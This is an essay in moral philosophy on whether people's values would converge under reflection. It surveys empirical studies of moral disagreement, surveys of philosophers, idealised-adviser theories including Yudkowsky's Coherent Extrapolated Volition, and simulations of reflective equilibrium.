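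The hormone results show that southerners reacted more strongly, but not that they thought violence was right. The letter experiment has a similar weakness. Brian Leiter, and Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser, have objected that northerners and southerners may agree that the killing was wrong and differ only in how strongly they condemn it or how readily they forgive it. An employer can indeed offer a killer a second chance without approving of what he did. The objection is weaker against Nisbett and Cohen's surveys, in which southerners were more likely than northerners to call violence "extremely justified" after various insults, and to say that a man who didn't respond violently was "not much of a man".

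Self-interested bias seems unlikely to explain the difference, because southerners would presumably apply the code to everyone, including people who had quarrelled with them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is also no evidence that southerners reason worse than northerners. Calling them irrational just because they accept the code would assume that the northerners are right.

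A factual disagreement is harder to rule out. The encyclopedia entry can't identify one, since both groups presumably agree that the job applicant's fiancée was unfaithful and that the word in the corridor was an insult. But the history of the code suggests one. If a herder's neighbours thought he was weak, they might steal his cattle, and his descendants may still believe that a man who backs down will suffer for it later. If they learned that backing down was now perfectly safe, some of them might give up the code. Others would say they would rather die than be dishonoured. The encyclopedia entry places the burden of argument on anyone who expects southerners to change their minds, but the opposite guess seems to need defending too. Researchers could test both guesses by giving people evidence about what happens to men who walk away, and then asking about insults again.

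### When everyone reads the same story

A thought experiment gives researchers more control over the facts. Kaiping Peng, Doris and their colleagues told American and Chinese students about a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence. Unless the authorities punish someone at once, the townspeople will riot and many people will die. The authorities don't know who the murderer is, so they frame an innocent man. The American students, all of European descent, tended to say this was wrong, while the Chinese students tended to say it was right and to hold the townspeople responsible for the man's punishment.

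The researchers also asked factual questions, including whether the man would suffer and whether riots would have caused suffering, and found no significant difference between the groups' answers. The town was imaginary, so neither group had anything to gain. This makes the experiment a better test than the letters to employers, although students may still have made their own assumptions about things the story left out, such as how likely the truth was to come out. Fitzpatrick discussed the results while they were still unpublished.

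Fitzpatrick thinks the two groups may agree on more than their answers suggest. The Chinese students blamed the townspeople for the man's punishment, so they seem to have thought that it wronged him. Perhaps both groups valued individual liberty and social harmony and differed only over how to weigh them. A moral realist may find such a disagreement less troubling than one about basic values, though *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023) rejects explaining disagreements away by pointing to shared values. A disagreement about weights is still serious for convergence, because the innocent man goes to prison on one view and not on the other.

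Fraser and Hauser think another case is more persuasive than honour. In 2010, Hauser and Linda Abarbanell reported that rural Mayans in Chiapas, Mexico, did not judge it worse to cause a harm by acting than to allow the same harm by failing to act. Mayans in a nearby town did, as did Western internet users. These groups disagreed about a principle, and the harm was the same whether it was caused or allowed. But the two Mayan groups presumably share much of their history, so the contrast between them suggests that people's views on this can change when they move to a town. We don't know whether those who changed their minds had learned something or had only adopted their neighbours' habits.

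Fitzpatrick has a more general objection to all these cases. He draws on a theory by Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, on which people pick up moral norms from those around them without much deliberation and then apply them automatically. That would explain why people may condemn sex between consenting adult siblings without being able to say what is wrong with it. If most moral judgements are like this, the students and employers have hardly begun to look for a reflective equilibrium. They disagree because they absorbed different norms, and we can't infer that they would still disagree after examining those norms.

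This is a strong reason not to treat the experiments as proof of fundamental disagreement, but it applies equally to agreement. If people in two countries both condemn theft, they too may have absorbed the norm without examining it, and might disagree about it if they did.

### Slavery, torture and the vote

Attitudes to honour have changed before. In 1804, the American vice president, Aaron Burr, killed Alexander Hamilton, a former treasury secretary, in a duel over disparaging remarks. Both were respected men, but nobody could fight a duel today and stay respectable. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that many disagreements that once seemed permanent have ended in this way, partly through moral argument, so we should expect today's disagreements to end too. He thought the best explanation for this agreement was that people were converging on moral truths that are far from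 obvious.

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), Michael Huemer argues that over centuries, societies around the world have moved towards liberal values, by which he means the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity, and opposition to gratuitous violence and coercion. Aristotle described the capture of slaves as a kind of hunting, but slavery is now illegal in every country. Medieval courts tortured suspected witches and executed people for stealing cabbages. In 1800 no country was a democracy by modern standards, and now about half are. The murder rate in Europe has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3.

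Huemer argues that natural selection can't explain these changes. Racial segregation lost respectability in the United States within a few decades of the 1960s, far too quickly for genes to have changed. We would also expect selection to favour loyalty to one's own group, a tendency that liberal values oppose. Culture can change faster, but Huemer asks why it kept changing in one direction. If industry made slavery unprofitable, it would be a remarkable coincidence for unrelated causes to make torture, conquest and the exclusion of women unpopular at about the same time. He thinks a simpler explanation is that people slowly overcame their biases and saw that these things were wrong, much as they gave up the theory that the body contains four humours.

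The changes were not independent, so the coincidence is smaller than it looks. Slavery in the Americas was a racist institution, so opponents of either slavery or racism had reason to attack the other. Campaigners for women's rights and for racial equality borrowed each other's language, and colonies that demanded independence usually did so in the name of popular government. Countries also copied and pressured one another. They negotiated the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights together, after a war that had frightened them, rather than each arriving at human rights separately.

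People can also come to agree for reasons that have nothing to do with evidence or argument. Hassan calls these reasons arational and gives several examples:

- **Conformity.** In a famous experiment from the 1930s, people in a dark room watched a spot of light that only appeared to move. They reported very different movements at first, but their reports grew closer when they had to give them in front of a group.
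- **Power and money.** Non-Muslims in early Islamic states had to pay a special tax, which gave them a reason to convert. Danish nobles who became Christians in the tenth century gained rich allies and some protection from the Germans. Their descendants then grew up with the new values and held them sincerely.
- **Trade and fashion.** People all over the world now buy the same phones and trainers, and nobody thinks they have discovered the truth about trainers.

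Hassan concludes that a general tendency towards agreement is no evidence for realism until historians show that people changed their minds for good reasons. The abolition of slavery suggests how difficult that would be. People had argued against slavery long before most countries abolished it, and some historical evidence suggests that the campaign succeeded only when wage labour became a workable alternative. So economic change seems to have influenced *when* slavery ended. But the lower cost of wage labour is no reason to think that slavery is wicked. Something else must explain that belief, possibly argument or conformity.

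Smith, Huemer and Hassan mainly argue about whether moral truths explain convergence. Whether reflection changed people's minds matters more to the question of whether they would converge. Someone who condemns dog fighting but eats meat from factory farms can be asked what the difference is. If she can't find one, she has to revise one of her views or live with the inconsistency. Campaigns for equality have relied heavily on this kind of challenge, which, like Sidgwick's axiom of justice, demands a reason for treating people differently. This is probably the best evidence that reflection has brought people's views closer together. But consistency doesn't determine which view to give up. The meat eater could stop eating meat or stop objecting to dog fights, and a man who notices that he treats foreigners and neighbours differently could become kinder to foreigners or harsher to neighbours.

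### Forty years of the World Values Survey

Huemer found it hard to think of any issue on which attitudes had moved in an illiberal direction. The World Values Survey, which has repeated many of its questions around the world since 1981, offers a partial check. Forty questions about values appeared in all seven rounds through 2022, and those rounds included more than 400,000 people in the 76 countries that took part at least twice.

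The average answers in different countries have moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The spread between countries grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61% on euthanasia and by 42% on whether children should learn obedience. The seven questions with the largest increases all concern personal freedom or obedience. The table gives examples, with answers about divorce and homosexuality on a scale from 0 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable). The figures for Canada and Hong Kong start in about 2000, and the others with each country's first survey.

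| Question | Country or territory | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is obedience an important quality in a child? | Australia | 39% yes | 18% yes |
| | Pakistan | 32% yes | 49% yes |
| Is divorce justifiable? | Australia | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| | Pakistan | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Is homosexuality justifiable? | Canada | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| | Hong Kong | 0.29 | 0.44 |

The gap between two societies can grow even when their values are converging on the same endpoint. Canada and Hong Kong both became more tolerant of homosexuality, and the gap grew because Canada changed faster. If Hong Kong is heading for the same level of tolerance, the gap will eventually close. But a difference in speed can't explain the answers about obedience, where Australia and Pakistan moved in opposite directions. On the seven questions that diverged most, average answers in Asia and Africa have hardly changed, while those in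 Europe, the Americas and Oceania have become steadily more liberal.

The survey is also a problem for simple economic explanations. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person rose from about $25,000 to about $50,000 in both Canada and Hong Kong. If wealth alone made people liberal, Canadians' and Hong Kongers' answers should have stayed about as far apart. Over the same four decades, neighbouring countries became more alike, and countries with similar religions tend to give similar answers. These patterns suggest that people take their values largely from those around them, as Fitzpatrick's psychology would predict.

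The survey doesn't refute Huemer, because none of the questions that diverged most is about slavery, torture or conquest. Agreement may have grown on those subjects while it declined on sex, death and the family. Most of the divergence also happened in the earlier rounds, and it has since slowed. The survey does show that forty years of trade, travel and shared media were not enough to make countries' values converge in general. It doesn't show whether reflection would, because the interviewers didn't ask people how hard they had thought about their answers.

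### People who argue for a living

Moral philosophers have thought harder about morality than most people, know the main arguments against their own views, and have time to answer them. Leiter therefore thinks that their disagreements are the best evidence against convergence, better than studies of how people react to being insulted in a corridor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* mentions two disagreements that look especially deep, one between utilitarians and Kantians about what makes acts right and one between egalitarians and libertarians about what justice requires. It adds that philosophers also dispute how deep these disagreements are.

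After more than two thousand years of argument, philosophers are almost evenly divided between three theories of how to act. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey of nearly 1,800 philosophers, about 32% accepted or leaned towards deontology (the view, associated with Kant, that duties limit what we may do to bring about good results). About 31% chose consequentialism, and about 37% chose virtue ethics, which starts from good character.

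Philosophers who study reasoning also disagree, and their disagreement is a fairer comparison here than astronomers' agreement about Jupiter. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Those who take both boxes point out that the million is already there or not, while those who take only the closed box point out that people who do so usually end up rich. In the same survey, about 39% would take both boxes and 31% only the closed one. About 36% said that a belief's justification depends only on things inside the believer's mind, and 50% said it doesn't.

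Philosophers disagree about the foundations of reasoning as well as those of ethics, so their disagreement about ethics is not good evidence that values converge less than principles of reasoning do. But people can disagree about foundations and agree about nearly everything else. Two epistemologists with different theories of justification will still read the same timetable and expect the same train. Ethics has some agreement of this kind, and about three quarters of the philosophers surveyed said they would not enter Nozick's experience machine. It also has practical disputes that closely follow the theoretical ones. A consequentialist and a deontologist may disagree about whether to frame an innocent man, and no observation comparable to the train's arrival would show which of them is right.

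We can't tell from the survey whether the philosophers' disagreements are fundamental. They may arise partly because the profession rewards people for defending a distinctive position and seldom for conceding that a rival is right. Their agreements may also partly reflect a common culture, since most respondents work in English-speaking or European universities.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found a more basic reason for caution in a 2012 study that gave philosophers and other people pairs of moral cases in different orders. People who first read about pushing a man to his death to save others were more likely to be just as harsh about a case like Switch, in which the death is only a side effect. The order affected philosophers' judgments at least as much as other people's. It even affected whether philosophers later accepted the principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means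 than as a side effect.

In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman reported that the effect persisted when they told philosophers to take their time and consider how different wording or a different order might have changed their answers. It also appeared among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about trolley cases. The philosophers' choices between a safe and a risky policy changed too, depending on whether the question described the same numbers in terms of people saved or people dying.

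These results make philosophers' disagreements weaker evidence of fundamental disagreement than Leiter supposes, since some of them may come from accidents that neither party would defend. But the results also do not support the expectation that reflection will bring people together. The philosophers who read the cases in different orders had the same facts, training and arguments, and they adjusted their principles and judgements to fit each other, as the method of reflective equilibrium recommends. Yet some ended up accepting the distinction between means and side effects while others rejected it.

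## Whether ideal reflection would lead to one result

The philosophers who read trolley cases in different orders had thought about ethics more than most people, but their reflection was far from ideal. With unlimited time, each could have considered the cases in every order, noticed that the order affected her judgments, and corrected for it. Several philosophers have defined what is right or good in terms of imaginary improvements like these. Their theories differ over whom to improve, how to improve them, and whether all the improved people must agree.

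### Observers and advisers

In 1952, the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if every ideal observer would approve of it. His ideal observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine how an act would affect everyone, has no stake in the outcome or special feelings for anyone involved, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Richard Brandt, who had recently published his study of the Hopi, objected that two such observers might still react differently. If one disapproved of the children's game with the birds and another approved, the game would be neither right nor wrong on Firth's definition.

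Later theories replaced the impartial observer with an adviser, an improved version of the person who needs the advice. Peter Railton's "Moral Realism" (1986) describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk because it would remind him of home. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to choose water, so water is better for him.

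The adviser says what the actual person should do, which may differ from what the adviser would do. In Michael Smith's example, a man has lost a game of squash so badly that he wants to hit his opponent with the racket. A perfectly calm version of him would walk over and shake hands, but would advise the angry man to leave the court, because the angry man can't trust himself that close to his opponent.

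Railton's account of a person's good doesn't require convergence, since Lonnie's adviser might want very different things for Lonnie than yours would want for you. Smith's account of reasons does require it, because he held in *The Moral Problem* that people have reasons to act only if all fully rational people would want the same thing done in the same circumstances. He expected that they would, and took past moral agreement as support.

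### Extrapolating everyone at once

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) applies idealisation to all of humanity and proposes the result as a goal for a very powerful AI. It begins with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in box B but asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there. Fred has decided on A, but in another sense he wants B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls this second want Fred's volition.

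The AI would find humanity's volition by predicting what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had become more like the people they wish they were, and had developed together. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real reason is that he hates Steve, but he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan, so the AI would not count the murder as part of his volition. But this result depends on Fred's opinion of his own hatred. A man who was proud of hating his enemies and wished he were less soft-hearted might become more dangerous under the same procedure.

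Yudkowsky left open whether everyone's extrapolated wishes would agree. The AI he proposed would act only where they cohered, and coherence would depend on how strong and settled the wishes were as well as how many people had them. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring about something specific. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

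This points to people's values without giving a compact account of them. It is a sensible approach when we don't know whether values converge, since the AI would do more if they overlapped a lot and less if they overlapped little. But people might also disagree about how to extrapolate. Yudkowsky's answer is to extrapolate people as they would wish, which means consulting their wishes before we know which version of those wishes to consult.

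### Many ways to improve a person

David Sobel argued in 1994 that full information is harder to imagine than it seems. To compare two lives properly, an adviser would have to know what living each one is like. But part of what it is like to grow up Amish may be not knowing the alternatives, and an adviser who has lived the alternatives can't have that experience. She might instead live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all her memories at the end, but Sobel doubted that anyone could hold so many memories at once and still appreciate each life as the person living it had.

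Connie Rosati added in 1995 that what people make of an experience depends on their character. An impatient woman who spends a year in a monastery learns what monastic life is like for an impatient person. To learn what a patient person gets from it, she would have to become patient, and to learn about a life of adventure she might have to change back. We would then have to decide which character she should have when she advises her original self. If that character is very different from her original one, the original woman may reasonably ask why she should follow the advice.

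The philosopher David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks that attitudes create value should want to idealise them. We trust an accurate watch over an inaccurate one because there is a correct time for it to show. If there is no independent truth about what is good for Lonnie, it isn't obvious why his informed wishes should count for more than his uninformed ones. Sobel, who had criticised full-information theories, replied in 2009 that Lonnie wants milk as he imagines it, and information lets him form a wish about milk as it really is. This is a good reason to correct his mistake about milk, but a weaker reason to make him cleverer, calmer or kinder, because those changes do more than give him a more accurate picture of his options.

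In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith examines the view that what you should value depends on what an idealised version of you would value. He had regarded this as roughly his best guess about ethics, but came to think it can't supply an authoritative standard without strong assumptions about where different idealisations would lead. If they lead to different values, a person needs a way to choose between them. She can use her present values, but then her present opinions about procedures get more authority than her other values, and it isn't clear why they should. Or she can ask what an idealised self would choose, but she doesn't yet know which idealised self to ask.

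Carlsmith imagines a greatly enhanced version of himself, which he calls "galaxy Joe". He could create galaxy Joe's favorite world, which he might not understand, or a world of happy puppies playing in the grass. He considers the puppies a fairly safe choice because he already knows their world is good. He concludes that people have to decide what kind of person to become, as well as try to discover what they would value at their best.

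These objections show that no single procedure is obviously correct, but not that different procedures would give different results. For example, any sensible way of informing Lonnie will lead to the conclusion that he shouldn't drink the milk. To learn how often the choice of procedure or starting point affects the result, we need a procedure precise enough to run many times.

### Putting numbers on reflective equilibrium

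Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned reflective equilibrium into such a procedure. A topic is a fixed set of sentences and the arguments that connect them. A person begins with some commitments, which are the sentences she accepts. She then looks for a theory, a consistent set of principles that implies other sentences in the topic. Three measures, each with a maximum of 1, determine how well she is doing.

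fit = 1 − (mismatches ÷ number of sentences in the topic)²

systematicity = 1 − ((number of principles − 1) ÷ number of sentences they imply)²

faithfulness = 1 − (starting commitments lost ÷ number of sentences in the topic)²

The measure of fit counts each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply as one mismatch, and each implication that she hasn't accepted as 0.3 of a mismatch. A principle counts as one of its own implications. Her score is a weighted average of the three measures. She first chooses the theory that scores highest given her commitments, then the commitments that score highest given that theory, and repeats the two steps until nothing changes. She reaches a full equilibrium if no other combination of theory and commitments would score higher and the theory implies exactly what she accepts.

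In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) illustrates the method with four sentences about familiar cases:

- **s1:** A judge may not have someone executed on a false charge, even if rioters will otherwise kill five hostages.
- **s2:** A bystander may divert a trolley so that it kills one worker and not five.
- **s3:** A bystander must not push a large man in front of a trolley to save five workers.
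- **s4:** A person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone.

Suppose someone starts with the commitments s1, s2 and s3, as many people would. The principle s4 implies s1 and s3 but contradicts s2. With weights of 0.55 for fit, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, she scores best by adopting s4 as her theory. She then gives up s2, keeps s1 and s3, and accepts s4 as a commitment, so her theory now implies everything she accepts.

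She could instead have kept all three verdicts and treated each as a separate principle. The table compares the two outcomes and adds a second set of weights from Freivogel's robustness tests: 0.46 for fit, 0.10 for systematicity and 0.44 for faithfulness.

| | Adopt s4 and give up s2 | Keep s1, s2 and s3 as principles |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | 1 | 1 |
| Systematicity | 1 | 0.75 |
| Faithfulness | 0.9375 | 1 |
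| Score with the first weights | 0.9938 | 0.9125 |
| Score with the second weights | 0.9725 | 0.9750 |

With the second weights, the best choice is to keep the verdict about diverting the trolley and do without a unifying principle. So two people could start with the same commitments, accept the same arguments, make no mistakes, and still disagree about whether to divert the trolley, because one cares more about simplicity and the other about her original judgements. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method itself requires particular weights, whether the right weights depend on the topic, or whether each person is free to choose her own.

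### Simulated people

Freivogel ran the procedure on 13,000 randomly generated topics, each with seven sentences and their negations. For each topic, he gave two imaginary people different random starting commitments, for 26,000 starting points in all. He used the first set of weights, which he had chosen because they often led to full equilibrium.

About half the starting points (13,621) led to at least one full equilibrium. Of these, 77% led to only one. From the others, a person could reach different equilibria, because two theories sometimes scored equally well and the program chose between them at random. In 2,444 pairs, each person could reach only one equilibrium, and in 648 of those pairs (27%), both reached the same one.

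Exact agreement is a demanding standard, so Freivogel also checked whether two people could combine their commitments without contradiction. Only 7% of pairs could before reflection, but 31% could after. However, 17% of the pairs that began with compatible commitments ended with incompatible ones. The average sentence-by-sentence similarity between two people rose from 0.46 to 0.57, where 1 is complete agreement. People who started closer together also tended to finish closer together.

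The amount of agreement depended on the weights, as the table shows for three of the five sets he tried.

| Weights for fit, systematicity and faithfulness | Compatible at the start | Compatible at the end | Same single equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 13% | 23% | 15% |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 7% | 31% | 27% |
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 18% | 57% | 34% |

Freivogel thinks systematicity explains much of the increase. Demanding a few principles with many implications rules out most theories and leaves fewer for people to settle on. This does produce convergence, but it works best on people who want simple values. Wei Dai and those who distrust simplification disagree about whether to want them. Freivogel also gave both people in each pair the same weights, and people who weighed simplicity differently would probably agree less.

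In a wider set of simulations, he took 30 topics and tried all 2,186 possible sets of starting commitments for each, a total of 65,580. In a typical topic, about 870 of these sets led to a full equilibrium, but to only 22 different ones. So critics who say that reflective equilibrium can justify as many views as people start with are wrong about this model. However, in all 30 topics, every sentence was part of one person's equilibrium and its negation was part of another's, so reflection did not settle any sentence for everyone.

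### Communities that consider one case at a time

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, reached a more pessimistic result with a different model. People in their model consider cases one at a time, as philosophers do when someone invents a new thought experiment. A case is a list of five features that are either present or absent, which makes 32 possible cases. A rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is how far another case can differ from the central one and still fall under the rule.

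When a person's intuition about a case conflicts with her rule, she can ignore the intuition, change the central case, change the tolerance, or set the case aside for later. Each person eventually sorts all 32 cases by a single rule, and there are 128 non-trivial ways to do so. Baumgaertner and Lassiter counted how many different results a community of ten people reached.

When the ten people had little in common at the start, they reached close to ten different results on average. They diverged less if they all started with the same rule, but having intuitions about more of the cases drove them further apart, because each intuition was another occasion to change the rule and different people changed it in different ways. Communities tended to reach only a few results when people also shared a strategy for handling conflicts, ranked the features' importance in the same way, had the same number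 of intuitions, and considered the cases in the same order. Baumgaertner and Lassiter find it very unlikely that real people would have so much in common.

They also tested whether it would help if people's intuitions followed a pattern, with a case seeming acceptable only if it had a certain feature. This helped when people had intuitions about only a few cases, but the benefit disappeared when they had more.

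The two models' results conflict less than they seem to. Baumgaertner and Lassiter counted only exact matches, so ten people who each differed about one or two cases would count as reaching ten different results. Freivogel also found that exact matches were uncommon, but he measured partial agreement too, and it rose. People in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model also never reconsider a case once they have sorted it. This guarantees that each person reaches an equilibrium, but it probably makes the order of cases matter more than it would if people could go back. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments suggest that order also affects real philosophers' judgments, though perhaps not as much.

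### What the models leave out

The people in these simulations work alone. Real people hear each other's arguments, and may start again if an equally careful friend has reached the opposite conclusion. *Precedent and interpersonal convergence in the method of reflective equilibrium* describes a model in which people also consider how others have classified cases. More connections between people made agreement on a single equilibrium more likely but did not guarantee it. Some of this agreement may be mere conformity, which would not show that the shared view was better than the ones people gave up.

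The models also leave out differences in how strongly people hold their convictions. In Freivogel's trolley example, giving up s2 is penalized exactly as much as giving up s1 would be, but most people are much surer that a judge must not frame an innocent person than that a bystander may divert a trolley. If people's strongest convictions are similar, and they mostly revise the weaker ones, they should converge more than they do in the simulations.

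Other omissions make agreement too easy. Both people in each of Freivogel's pairs accept the same arguments, so they never disagree about what follows from what. Nobody in his model thinks of a new concept or has an experience that changes how a case seems. Real topics are also much larger than the model's seven sentences, and Freivogel expects that larger topics would allow more ties and therefore more possible outcomes.

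Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, compared four versions of Beisbart and colleagues' model and found that its behaviour depended crucially on the number of sentences and the weights. They drew no general conclusion about which version performed best. The simulations are therefore good evidence that reflection can bring people closer without making them agree, but we can infer little about human beings from the percentages.

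### Agreement that may not last

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that even with far more time, wealth and technology than they have now, people would be unlikely to both converge widely on the best view of what is good and act on it.

People with very different values agree today that health, wealth and freedom are good. But these are useful for almost any purpose, so this agreement doesn't show that people have the same ultimate goals. A hedonist and someone who thinks the good life is getting what you want will both support a new hospital. If technology later allowed them to design any life they liked, the hedonist might choose a life of unbroken bliss with hardly any wishes left, and the other person would see little value in it.

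Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church ended its support for polygamy in 1890, after the American government pressed it to do so and the church's president reported a revelation. Most Mormons now sincerely disapprove of polygamy, but that doesn't show that reflection would lead people to reject it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people have hardly begun to reflect. Two people who leave the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but if they walk a hundred miles they may be very far apart. In one version of this comparison, reflection is a random walk, with each step in a random direction. The typical distance between two walkers then grows with the square root of the number of steps. They are about 14 steps apart after 100 steps and about 141 apart after 10,000.

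The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers together. If both moved a tenth of the way towards the same landmark before each random step, the typical distance between them would level off at about three steps, however long they walked. A shared human nature, good arguments or moral truth might act as such a landmark. The random walk therefore illustrates what would happen if reflection had no common direction, but it isn't evidence that reflection lacks one.

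### Free parameters

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main reason to doubt a common direction is that ethics has many "free parameters", details that a general theory leaves open. Two people who both became classical utilitarians after long reflection would still have to decide what pleasure is, which kinds of experience contain the most of it, and what sorts of brain produce those experiences most efficiently. People with other moral views would also have to settle whether anything besides welfare matters, how to trade one good against another, and exactly how quickly additional amounts of a good lose value.

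The method of reflection has further free parameters. People have to decide how to resolve conflicts among their own wishes, how much weight to give simplicity, and how far they are willing to move from their present views. The weights in Beisbart and colleagues' model are parameters of this kind, and changing them can reverse a verdict, as in the trolley example.

If moral realism is true, people are more likely to reach the same moral beliefs, because there is a truth for them to find. But Moorhouse and MacAskill think that this truth would probably strike most people as strange, and that people might not act on it. Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs motivate people by their nature. If these beliefs do, people may avoid learning truths that would make them act against their own interests, much as some people avoid hearing about their duty to give to charity. If not, people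 may accept that they ought to give to charity but not do it.

If realism is false, the good is less likely to be so remote from what people want, at least on views that define it by each person's own idealised wishes. But then no independent truth would make those wishes converge. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that shared human preferences are too weak to do this alone, and compare it to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack. They therefore find it more plausible either that nearly all thoughtful beings would converge or that not even humans would, than that humans would converge with each other but not with aliens.

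This conclusion depends on how much agreement we require. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would agree closely enough for each to regard the same use of the galaxies as nearly the best possible. They argue elsewhere that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, so a small disagreement about pleasure could matter enormously. For values to converge in the sense that reasoning does, reflection only has to keep reducing disagreement. Two people could go from disagreeing about slavery, animals and the duty to help strangers to disagreeing only about which kind of bliss is best. They would have converged a great deal, even if they still had incompatible plans for the galaxies.

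### Why reflection might still bring people together

Optimists can start with the factual errors and mistakes in reasoning that everyone would want to remove. If two people have similar basic values and disagree mostly because of such mistakes, correcting the mistakes should bring them closer. But correction can also reveal a disagreement that a shared mistake had hidden, as it did in the dispute over the dam and the salmon, so this argument works only if basic values are already fairly similar.

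Evidence from different cultures suggests that people share many of their starting commitments. Freivogel's simulated people began with random commitments, whereas real people dislike pain, care about their children and resent cheats. Similar starting points led to similar results in his simulations, so real people should end up closer together than his random pairs did. But the philosopher Michael DePaul, who defends reflective equilibrium, expects it to lead people to a small number of significantly different views.

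Some readers told Moorhouse and MacAskill they expected that, after reflection, they would want other people's wishes to be fulfilled. Two people who both felt this way could agree on a world that suited them both, even if their other tastes stayed different. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that such goodwill would survive enormous changes in both people, and compare the hope to a six-year-old's certainty that she and her classmate will be best friends forever. Their doubt is reasonable for beings as strange as galaxy Joe, but much less convincing for people who remain recognisably human, since many people keep caring about friends and relatives whose values have moved away from theirs.

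### Free parameters and priors

Reasoning about facts has free parameters too. Bayes' rule doesn't determine anyone's priors, and scientists have no agreed rule for how much accuracy to give up for a simpler theory. They still agree about a great deal, because evidence can make such differences unimportant, as it did for Ruth and Omar's priors about the coin.

Suppose Ruth and Omar also disagree about promises. Ruth thinks it is right to break a certain promise if that would produce at least 10 more units of good than keeping it, and Omar thinks it would take at least 100. They disagree only when the gain is at least 10 but less than 100. If they apply their own thresholds to a thousand new cases, they will end up just as far apart as they began. A coin toss was evidence because neither of them chose how it landed, but here each verdict comes from the threshold in dispute.

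Their thresholds could converge if they also had reactions to cases that were independent of those thresholds. Breaking her promise for a gain of 20 might seem like a betrayal to Ruth when she imagines it, and keeping his at a cost of 80 might seem heartless to Omar. If both gave weight to such reactions, Ruth would raise her threshold and Omar would lower his. Similar reactions could then serve the same purpose as coin tosses, as long as Ruth and Omar kept having them as they reflected and neither explained them away.
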